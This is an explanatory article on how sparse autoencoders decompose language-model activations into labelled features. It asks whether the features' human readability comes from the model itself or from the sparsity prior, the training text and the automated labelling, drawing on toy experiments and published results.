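# Whether sparsity priors and text data make dictionary-learned features look human

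## How dictionary learning turns activations into labelled features

Dictionary learning breaks a neural network's internal state into parts that people can inspect one at a time. It is used mostly on large language models, in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set. Many of these directions can be described in plain English, such as "Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". The language model may compute with such concepts because it learned from human text. But the procedure that finds and labels the directions may also favour human-looking parts, whether or not the model uses them. To use the labels to explain how a model works, researchers need to know how much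 of the human-like appearance comes from the model and how much from the procedure.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often contains thousands of numbers. Later layers use these activations to predict the next token. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron. Interpreting a language model's activations one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

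The usual explanation is superposition. A feature here means a variable that the model itself represents or uses. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, activity along one looks like faint activity along its neighbours. This interference stays low as long as few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the required relative sizes as far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

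In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers had built the features into the data, so they could check the result against them. Nobody has a list of the true features for a language model, so superposition in language models remains a hypothesis, though a well-supported one.

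To avoid the problem, Bricken and colleagues tried training language models whose neurons were sparse from the start, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A correctly and otherwise has to choose among three equally likely tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on both features, so researchers leave the model as it is and decompose its activations afterwards.

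### The sparse autoencoder

To train an SAE, researchers choose a layer, run the model over a large body of text and save the activation at each token. Bricken and colleagues used eight billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The SAE has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation. Its hidden units are called latents, and each may or may not correspond to a feature.

The encoder computes how active each latent is. Latent i has a vector eᵢ and an offset bᵢ, and for an activation x its value is

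fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that the latent stays silent unless x points far enough in its direction. After training, nearly all the values are zero for any one token, and the full list of them is the sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions dᵢ of the active latents, each multiplied by its value, plus a constant vector c:

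x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the loss is the average over tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets how much error is traded for less activity. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match. Neither term depends on how the model later uses the activation.

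With more latents than dimensions, infinitely many codes can reproduce the same activation, and reconstruction error alone does not distinguish between them. The choice depends on the sparsity prior, the assumption that few latents are active at once, which the penalty imposes. This is a sensible way to recover the model's features if they are sparse, but the SAE will return a sparse code even if some of them are not.

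Researchers would like to keep L0, the average number of latents active on one token, low. A count has no slope that training can use, so they penalise the L1 norm instead. For a single latent with a direction of length 1, a true strength a and an activation f, the SAE minimises (a − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so the penalty pulls every active latent below its true value and sets the weakest ones to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a top-k rule, under which the encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and k fixes L0 directly.

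Researchers usually judge an SAE by its L0 and its explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of its squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. All three had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance, but about 65% of the latents in the largest were dead, meaning they never fired in ten million tokens. Figures like these are weak evidence of whether the latents are features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation its own latent, and the result would have no structure. Their own largest SAE had 16 million latents and read activations from GPT-4. When they replaced the original activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a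 model trained with 10% of the compute, so the latents miss a good deal of what GPT-4 uses.

### From a latent to an English label

After training, each latent has a number but no name. To find out what latent 31,164,353 in the largest Claude SAE responds to, Templeton and colleagues ran text through the model and the SAE, recorded the latent's value at every token, and ranked the passages by how strongly they activated it. Nearly all the top passages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers named the latent after it. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the text fitted this name at about a thousand activations. It judged the text at strong activations highly consistent with the name, but weaker activations also occurred on mentions of other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online commentary,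 objects that naming a latent after its strongest activations gives false comfort, because most of the time that this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline in which the explainer model receives 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. The explainer is told to describe concisely what the examples have in common and may ignore uninformative ones. One latent in the paper fires in phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with the sense of a return or reversal.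 Labels written from the strongest activations alone are specific but do not fit the weaker ones, while labels written from the whole range can become so broad that they mean little.

The explainer will produce a label for almost anything, so its labels need testing. An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model, given only the label, can tell where the latent is active. In the original method, simulation, a model predicts the latent's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for the first five latents in one of its dictionaries. A latent labelled as words beginning with "w" scored 0.55 and one labelled as legal terms scored 0.19. One labelled "actions performed by a subject or object"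 scored −0.11, so although the label is readable, the predictions made from it were negatively correlated with the real values.

Two tests that need less compute have largely replaced simulation. In detection, the scoring model sees whole snippets and identifies which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees snippets with certain tokens marked and judges whether the latent activates on those tokens. Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

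Intruder detection tests a latent without a label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, show a judge four snippets that activate a latent and one that does not, and ask for the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the researchers judged 56 latents from a small language model themselves, they averaged 65%. A third of the latents scored above 80% and one in seven below 30%. The latent's meaning doesn't have to fit into a sentence, but a person or a language model still has to see what the four snippets share, so a latent that tracked something real but unfamiliar would fail the test.

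A wrong label can also get a high score. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every use of "stop" scored highly under the older method, which mostly tested whether the label covered the latent's activations and hardly tested whether it also covered text that doesn't activate the latent. They warn that this illusion of interpretability gets worse as SAEs grow and latents become more specific.

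Scores for single latents are also noisy. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the label, and found that these choices together affected scores more than the design of the SAE did. For simulation on one small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance. For every test except fuzzing, the ten best latents on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. Average scores were fairly stable, so a claim that latents as a group are more readable than neurons is much safer than a claim about any particular latent.

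### Features of the activations and features of the model

As a group, latents are very readable. Bricken and colleagues had an annotator rate latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The annotator could not form a hypothesis about the median neuron, but had a confident and specific one for the median latent. Anthropic lists latents in Claude for San Francisco, Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology and function calls. It is odd that a method with no access to a human vocabulary keeps finding things that people already had words for. Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as human-understandable concepts because a network that predicts how proteins fold may well rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised.

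Some work with SAEs relies on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, the view that a network's whole computation consists of features, each with its own direction and a meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Superposition does not require an assumption this strong. A network could hold variables like a loop counter, which has an exact job inside a computer program but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Even if each of these variables had a clean direction, no collection of text snippets would explain them.

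Whether readable latents tell us about the model depends on whether the dictionary captures features of the activations or features of the model. Features of the activations are parts that describe the statistics of the activations well. One way to make this exact is to find the decomposition that encodes the activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the parts that the model itself uses in its computation. We can define them with a graph in which each candidate feature is a node and an arrow runs from one feature to another if the first helps to compute the second. The features of the model are then the decomposition that makes the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible, with few arrows and with separate clusters for separate jobs.

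The shortest description of a model's activations can easily differ from the simplest graph of its computation. Suppose that in some corpus every text with American spelling also gives temperatures in Fahrenheit. The shortest description of the activations would use one part, "American text", for both. But if one later circuit uses the spelling to choose between "color" and "colour" while another uses the unit to predict plausible temperatures, the simplest graph needs two nodes. Training a dictionary on the activations can't reveal this, because the training data doesn't include the later circuits. A sparse dictionary can also merge two of the model's variables, such as colour and shape, into one latent for "blue square". *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that nothing guarantees that what an SAE finds reflects the model's causal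 structure.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) observes that labels are based entirely on where a latent is active in text, which is in principle independent of how the latent affects the model's behaviour. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model more likely to produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Across their sample, latents with higher fuzzing scores had, if anything, slightly less explainable effects on the output.

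### Inherited and manufactured readability

Features can come to look human at several steps between the text and the label. The model learned from human writing and may have taken over its categories. The corpus used to train the SAE is also human writing, and its regularities show up in the activations even where the model does not use them. Sampling one activation per token favours features recognisable at a single word. The sparsity prior favours features that are rarely active but account for a lot when they are, a pattern that names and topics follow in text. Finally, labelling selects for features that a language model can describe from a few snippets.

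Readability is inherited if the model uses human concepts it learned from human text, and manufactured if the method produces human-looking parts that the model does not use. The two look the same in a list of labels, but they should lead to different results when researchers intervene.

If latents inherit their readability from the model, changing a latent should change the model's output in the way its label suggests. Scrambling the model's weights should ruin the readable latents, except perhaps those that only detect a particular word. A method that starts from the model's computation, such as a transcoder or parameter decomposition, should find much the same concepts. Some latents should also be left without names. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) recounts a 2025 argument by Hewitt and colleagues that people and machines share some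 concepts while each has some of its own.

If the sparsity penalty and the SAE's training text make features readable, the features should stay readable when the model's weights are scrambled, because their readability never depended on what the model had learned. The set of concepts should change when researchers change the penalty or the training text but not the model. Labels should predict where a latent is active much better than they predict its effect on the model, and a method that starts from the model's computation should divide the model differently.

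Early evidence is mixed on whether readable latents reflect the model itself. One latent in the small model of Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE had no access to the model's output during training, so the match between label and effect is good evidence that the model uses this latent, or something close to it. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE trained on text alone, so the link between picture and words must have come from Claude. However, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in many settings, models with random weights gave interpretability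 scores similar to those of trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports readable latents from SAEs in which part of the dictionary was random and never trained.

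## What a sparsity penalty rewards

The sparsity prior determines which of the many possible codes an SAE returns. If the prior tends to select parts that people can name, some of the latents' readability comes from the prior rather than the model. Whether the prior does this depends on which codes receive a low penalty.

### The penalty as a prior

The SAE's loss follows from a simple assumption about where activations come from. Suppose each activation x is a sum of dictionary directions of length 1, each multiplied by the value of its latent, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every dimension. Suppose also that each value fᵢ follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides:

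p(fᵢ) = (1/2b) exp(−|fᵢ|/b)

A small b means that values are usually close to zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the activation is proportional to the probability of the activation given the code, times the prior probability of the code. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log p(f | x) = −‖x − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² / 2σ² − Σᵢ |fᵢ| / b + constant

After multiplying by −2σ², the most probable code is the one that minimises

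‖x − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² + (2σ²/b) Σᵢ |fᵢ|

This is squared error plus an L1 penalty, with λ = 2σ²/b. The code that minimizes it is the maximum a posteriori estimate. An SAE's latents cannot be negative, so only the right-hand half of the Laplace curve applies. The SAE's encoder also estimates the code in one step instead of searching for the best one.

In the derivation, adding the penalties of individual latents amounts to multiplying their probabilities, so the prior assumes that latents are independent of one another and from one token to the next. All latents share the same b, so the prior gives the same expected activity to a latent for commas and a latent for Rosalind Franklin. The prior contains no information about language, people or the model's later layers, so it can favour human concepts only if those concepts happen to be sparse.

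The top-k rule instead allows at most k latents to be active, however much of the activation another latent would explain. It does not penalize strong activity. This corresponds to a prior under which all codes with at most k active latents are equally likely and all other codes are impossible.

In 1996 the vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field used this method to train a sparse code on small patches of photographs of natural scenes. The learned directions were short edges, each with its own position and orientation, much like the patterns that drive cells in the primary visual cortex. This result depended on both the sparsity prior and the photographs. Principal component analysis, which has no sparsity prior, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch, and random pixels contain no edges to find. Olshausen and Field decomposed pixels, not the activations of a trained network,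 so a sparsity prior and a structured dataset can produce meaningful parts without any model to take them from. However, the match with the visual cortex suggests that a sparse code can also come close to the parts that a working system uses.

### Why "red square" costs less than "red" and "square"

The standard example of a sparsity prior favouring the wrong features involves coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents colour (red or blue) and shape (square or circle) with four directions of length 1, all at right angles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A red square then produces the activation "red plus square", whose length is √2, or about 1.41. An SAE with separate latents for colours and shapes needs two of them at strength 1, giving an L1 norm of 2. An SAE with one latent for each combination needs a single latent, pointing halfway between red and square, at strength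 1.41. The combined latent therefore gets a lower penalty whether the SAE penalises the L1 norm (1.41 rather than 2) or the number of active latents (one rather than two).

Adjusting λ does not help, because the compound latent has a lower loss than the two separate latents at every positive λ until the penalty sets all the latents to zero. A latent of true strength a shrinks to a − λ/2, which leaves a loss of λa − λ²/4. At λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.139 for the compound and 0.195 for the two separate latents together.

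Only one of the two dictionaries matches the variables that the later layers use, but labels would not reveal the mistake in the other. "Red square" is as easy to understand as "red", and a scoring model could predict where the latent is active just as well.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the prediction on a network with two hidden dimensions, using data modelled on the colours and shapes in Olah's note *Distributed Representations* (2023). Each input combined one of two features from one group with one of two from another. Of the five SAEs they trained on the network's activations, only one found any true feature. The rest of the latents were mixtures. Varying the learning rate and the penalty weight over two orders of magnitude hardly helped. When features appeared alone in 75% of the inputs, more SAEs found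 true features, but not reliably.

Readers of the post objected that the result might not be a failure. The SAE receives only activations, and the same activations could have come from a different set of "true" features, rotated by 45 degrees. In the version where the two features were always equally strong, the data lay along the diagonals, so the mixtures were the natural way to describe them. This is a fair defence of the SAE as a description of the activations, but it also implies that the activations did not contain the information needed to choose the right features.

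The critics who use coloured shapes against SAEs also give a counterexample to their own argument. Suppose that k features from each group are active at once, instead of one. A dictionary with a separate latent for each feature then has 2k active latents, while a dictionary of compounds has k², because every pair whose members are both present fires. A sparser code could pair the features off and use only k compounds, but an SAE's encoder computes each latent separately and has no simple way to settle on one pairing. If all the features are equally strong, the sparsity penalties are as follows.

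| Features active in each group | Active latents, compound | Active latents, separate | L1 cost, compound | L1 cost, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 4.24 | 6 |

When k is at least 3, the separate features need fewer active latents, so an SAE that limits the count should find them. The L1 penalty is still lower for the compounds, because each of the k² compound latents needs a strength of only √2/k. The counterexample therefore works for a top-k rule but not for an L1 penalty. Even where separate latents would be sparser, the model's later layers might use the compounds.

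The size of the dictionary limits how far the L1 penalty can favour compounds over separate features. With n colours and n shapes, there are 2n separate features and n² compounds, or 200 against 10,000 if n is 100. The dictionary also has to cover the rest of the corpus, and few topics are common enough to justify 10,000 latents. Anders and colleagues therefore expected the problem to fade as the groups grow, except for pairs of features that nearly always occur together. But dictionary size limits the penalty only while latents are scarce, and researchers have been training larger and larger dictionaries.

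When latents are limited, those for compounds can also crowd out rare features. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, imagines an SAE with three latents and three features, two of them common and often found together, and one rare. The SAE may use its latents for the first common feature alone, the second alone and the pair, leaving none for the rare feature. With the numbers above and λ = 0.1, a latent for the pair reduces the loss by about 0.056 each time the pair occurs, while omitting the rare feature increases it by about 0.9 each time that feature occurs. The SAE therefore drops the rare feature once the pair is more than about 16 times as common, and the omission can't be detected by reading a list of the remaining latents, even if they are all readable.

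### Feature splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer and found that one broad latent in a small dictionary often became several narrow ones in a larger dictionary, which they called feature splitting. A latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose split into one mostly for complex analysis and another for topology and abstract algebra.

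Bricken and colleagues suggested that the true features might be very numerous and very specific, and that small dictionaries summarize them coarsely. Till thinks large dictionaries are combining features instead. If the model has separate features for "the", for mathematical prose and for topology, a single latent for all three together reduces activity, as "red square" does, and a larger dictionary has room for more such combinations. Both explanations predict families of similar latents with increasingly specific labels, so we cannot use the labels to choose between them.

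Till proposed penalising latents with similar directions, assuming that the model's own features are nearly at right angles to each other. A commenter tried this on a dictionary of 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, while L0 rose from about 17 to 18. If this result holds up, two rather different dictionaries can fit the same activations almost equally well, but it does not show that the less crowded one is right. The same penalty failed in the toy network of Anders and colleagues because the mixtures were already as far apart as the true features.

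Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it using first-letter identification, a task in which they knew every right answer. They found latents that seemed to detect a first letter but failed to fire on some tokens that began with it. The arithmetic is the same as for the red square. Suppose one feature means "starts with S" and another means "snake", so the first is present whenever the second is. The SAE can activate one fewer latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the snake latent and leaving the general latent inactive on that word. The general latent then fires on words that start with S, except "snake" and some others, although its top examples all fit the simpler label.

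To measure this, the researchers used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They trained a classifier to recognise a first letter from the k most useful latents, and treated a jump in accuracy from k to k + 1 latents as a sign that the feature had split. Splitting was more frequent in sparser SAEs, and *A is for Absorption* reports more absorption in wider and sparser ones. Changing the width or sparsity did not eliminate absorption, which the researchers attribute to rewarding sparsity when features occur together.

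Making the dictionary smaller causes a different error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are true features merges parts of correlated features into one latent. This happens because the SAE is trained to minimize reconstruction error, not because of the sparsity penalty. If a feature has no latent of its own, adding a little of its direction to a correlated latent reduces the average error.

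Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low and also learn mixtures when it is too high. They developed a way to estimate the correct L0, which recovers the true value in toy models. In language models, the estimate agrees with the L0 at which a few latents best predict properties that researchers have chosen to test. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. The extra sparsity pushes these SAEs towards mixing correlated features.

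### Latents made of smaller latents

If large dictionaries contain compounds, it should be possible to take them apart. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried this with SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, to find out whether SAEs find a set of units that is unique, complete and indivisible.

They first moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so they carried information it had missed. For example, a latent for "make sure" in a dictionary of 1,536 had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768, and the smaller SAE made larger errors where that phrase occurred. Adding other latents made the reconstructions worse, because they repeated information that was already there. These latents had to replace existing ones, and some of them resembled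 several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a compound would.

The researchers then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to rebuild each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the rugby latent included sport, words starting with R and references to Ireland. Those of the latent for Android, the operating system, included mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

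The evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations of what small ones contain is good, and it goes beyond a few lucky examples. Given the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also closely resembled latents from an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on GPT-2's activations.

The meta-SAE experiment is weaker evidence about what GPT-2 computes with. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its breakdown leaves out nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another. It also has its own sparsity prior and could build compounds at the lower level. A model might well need an Einstein feature to recall facts about him that do not follow from his being a famous German scientist. The experiment does establish that readability is a poor guide to the right level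 of detail, since "Einstein", "scientist" and "German" are all readable. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, which is sensible for a tool but means that the user partly decides which concepts appear.

### Are sparse variables the readable ones?

A compound like "red square" is readable because its parts are. The prior could also make latents more readable than the model's variables by favouring things that people have words for. Most names and nouns apply to very few tokens. People have little use for a word that applies to half of all text, because it would do little to tell one passage from another. Labelling adds to the effect because the explainer works from a few dozen snippets. Snippets that activate a rare latent have something conspicuous in common, while those that activate a latent on every third token look like ordinary text.

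The variables that are best for computing with need not be sparse. Temperature and volume, for example, describe a gas well because each always has a value and the two can vary independently. Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first half converts each request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws the animal from those numbers. An SAE trained on the second half would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", since only one animal is present at a time. A larger SAE might add "fat giraffe". These are good labels, but the second half of the network has no giraffe variable. Someone who set the fifty numbers by hand could make it draw an animal that never appeared in its training data, and a list of animals would not explain how the network could do this.

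Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model, unlike this network, does thousands of different jobs but only a few at once. The variables for Latin grammar are of no use in the middle of a computer program, so even variables that are dense within one job are sparse across the corpus. A dictionary of limited size may also represent one job by its fifty variables because it doesn't have a thousand latents to spare for individual animals. The variety of jobs is a good reason to expect some sparsity in language models, but it doesn't settle how an SAE will divide up each job. A larger dictionary has more latents available to represent animals individually.

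In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested the link between sparsity and readability by building sparsity into the model. They trained small five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. In each layer of their main model, 8,192 neurons compute values from a 256-number vector, and a top-k rule keeps the eight largest values. The sparse units are the model's own neurons, so no second network is needed to extract them.

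The researchers measured readability by detection on 100 random neurons. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, labelled each neuron and then sorted 20 new examples into active and silent. Random guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, a dense model that predicted the stories equally well scored 0.605, and a dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 0.667. So most of the gain comes from the top-k rule, and little from the extra neurons. One neuron responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to loud noises, and a third to the moral at the end of a story.

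The sparse neurons that Bricken and colleagues trained stayed polysemantic, which they attributed to the model having fewer neurons than features. The Sparse Transformer has many more neurons, and its readability requires them. The dense model that matched its predictions needed only an eighth as many.

This model's predictions also depend on its readable neurons. One prompt is a story in which hungry Jack goes looking for something to eat, cut off before the word "eat". The model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping only eleven neurons preserves 95% of that probability, and removing those eleven cuts it to a fifth. Setting the neuron for hunger to a strongly negative value made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, Korznikov and colleagues found a set of at most 50 neurons that preserved 95% of the probability.

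These results support both sides. Sparse units can be both readable and causally important, so readability is not itself a sign of an artefact. But sparse and dense models trained on the same stories differed greatly in how readable their neurons were, even though two of them predicted the stories equally well. Training on simple stories was not enough to make neurons readable, but adding the sparsity constraint was. An ordinary language model is trained without this constraint. An SAE imposes it afterwards, on a model that may or may not be organised in a similar way.

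A further experiment suggests how a dense model could hide a sparse one. The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings, while each sparse neuron was spread over only about 20 dense ones. Superposition predicts this pattern, and a sparse decomposition would be the right way to interpret such a layer. However, the dense layer had this hidden sparse structure because it was trained to copy a sparse layer. Even in the sparse model, an SAE given the correct size and sparsity only partly recovered the neurons' directions. The stories are also simple, and a model of this size has little room for abstract variables. The scoring may also favor sparse neurons, because passages where a rare neuron is active differ more obviously from passages where it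 is inactive.

### Variables that are nearly always on

An L1 penalty adds to the loss whenever a latent is active, so a latent active on half of all tokens incurs it 5,000 times as often as one active on one token in 10,000. The more active latent will remain after training only if it accounts for a lot of the activation. Yet many SAEs contain latents that are active on between 10% and 50% of tokens. The text snippets that activate them have no obvious theme, and some researchers have added further penalties to remove these latents.

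Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that this would throw away part of the model. They took the activations from a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions covered by the dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse latents, the new SAE did learn dense ones. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations rather than an accident of training.

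Many SAE latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Since a latent's activation cannot be negative, the SAE needs two latents to represent a variable that can be positive or negative. The pair then looks like two separate things to label, when the model may have only one variable.

The researchers found jobs for several groups:

- Some latents track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. The model needs this information everywhere, for example to judge when a full stop is due.
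- Some regulate how confident the model is. Removing the direction of one such latent changed how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, although the latent favoured no sensible set of words.
- In a late layer, some raise or lower the probability of all tokens that start with a given letter. These made up a fifth of the dense latents there.
- Some early latents separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the words that hold a sentence together.

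Another group of latents does not seem to have a fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of opposite latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one side or the other and had a language model judge which concept the continuation favoured. For the pairs that worked best, at most 5% of the judge's verdicts were "unclear" when it had examples from the same text, compared with between 53% and 80% when the examples came from other texts. These latents may store whichever topic is current. The usual labelling method is to look for one meaning across many texts, so it would describe such a latent badly however important it was.

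Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. Some of the others may be noisy sums of sparse features, and even the useful latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the model's own variables. Still, interventions on some of these directions had specific effects, which is strong evidence that models use dense variables. A sparsity prior penalizes such variables, and ordinary labels fit them poorly, so researchers who judge a dictionary by how sparse and readable it is will tend to undercount dense variables.

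Critics of sparsity sometimes argue that guessing at the structure of a model's ontology is hopeless unless the guess is right in every detail. The best reply is what SAEs found. Sparsity is a crude requirement that unintelligible, random-looking codes could also have satisfied, yet SAEs returned latents for Arabic script, immunology and the Golden Gate Bridge, which are far more intelligible than neurons. The sparsity prior must therefore have found structure that was already there, rather than creating readability from nothing. This does not establish that the structure belongs to the model, because rare, nameable topics are also present in the text that researchers feed through it, just as edges were present in Olshausen and Field's photographs.

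## Which concepts each type of autoencoder can find

The sparsity prior determines which codes get a low penalty, but an SAE can return only codes its encoder can compute. Because the encoder is a single layer, each latent can fire only in a region of a certain shape. If the activations for a concept fill a region of another shape, the SAE will mix the concept with others or split it across several latents, even if the model uses it as one variable.

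### Encoders as projections

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the common encoders as variations on the same two steps. The encoder first computes eᵢ · x + bᵢ for every latent. It then projects this list of numbers, which means replacing it with the nearest list that satisfies a constraint. ReLU requires that no value be negative, so (3, −1, 2) becomes (3, 0, 2). Top-k adds the constraint that at most k values can be nonzero, so with k = 1 the same list becomes (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets any value below it to zero.

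The constraint determines the shape of the region where a latent fires. A ReLU latent fires wherever eᵢ · x + bᵢ is positive. This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Either kind of latent can respond to one concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

A top-k latent fires only if its value is among the k largest, so the region where it fires depends on the values of the other latents. If we ignore the offsets, doubling the length of an activation doubles every value and leaves their order unchanged. The regions are therefore pyramids with their tips at the origin, and the SAE separates concepts by angle. Since k is the same for every token, using top-k also means assuming that every concept needs the same number of latents.

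Both assumptions can fail for language models. Some networks store information in the length of an activation as well as its direction. Concepts also differ in dimension. Researchers have found a single direction that represents whether a statement is true, but a two-dimensional plane that represents the days of the week.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to show that a different constraint reveals different concepts. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and the encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype. It multiplies these distances by a negative constant, then finds the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. These numbers are the latent values. With a constant of −1, squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 3 give latent values of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. An activation may activate only one latent if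 it is close to that latent's prototype, and it activates more if it lies between several prototypes.

| Encoder | Constraint on the code | Region where a latent fires | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No negative values | Half-space | Separable by a flat boundary |
| JumpReLU | Zero, or above a threshold | Half-space | Separable by a flat boundary |
| Top-k | No negative values, at most k above zero | Pyramids from the origin | Separable by angle, equal in dimension |
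| SpaDE | No negative values, sum of 1 | Neighbourhood of a prototype | Separable by distance |

### Concepts that break the assumptions

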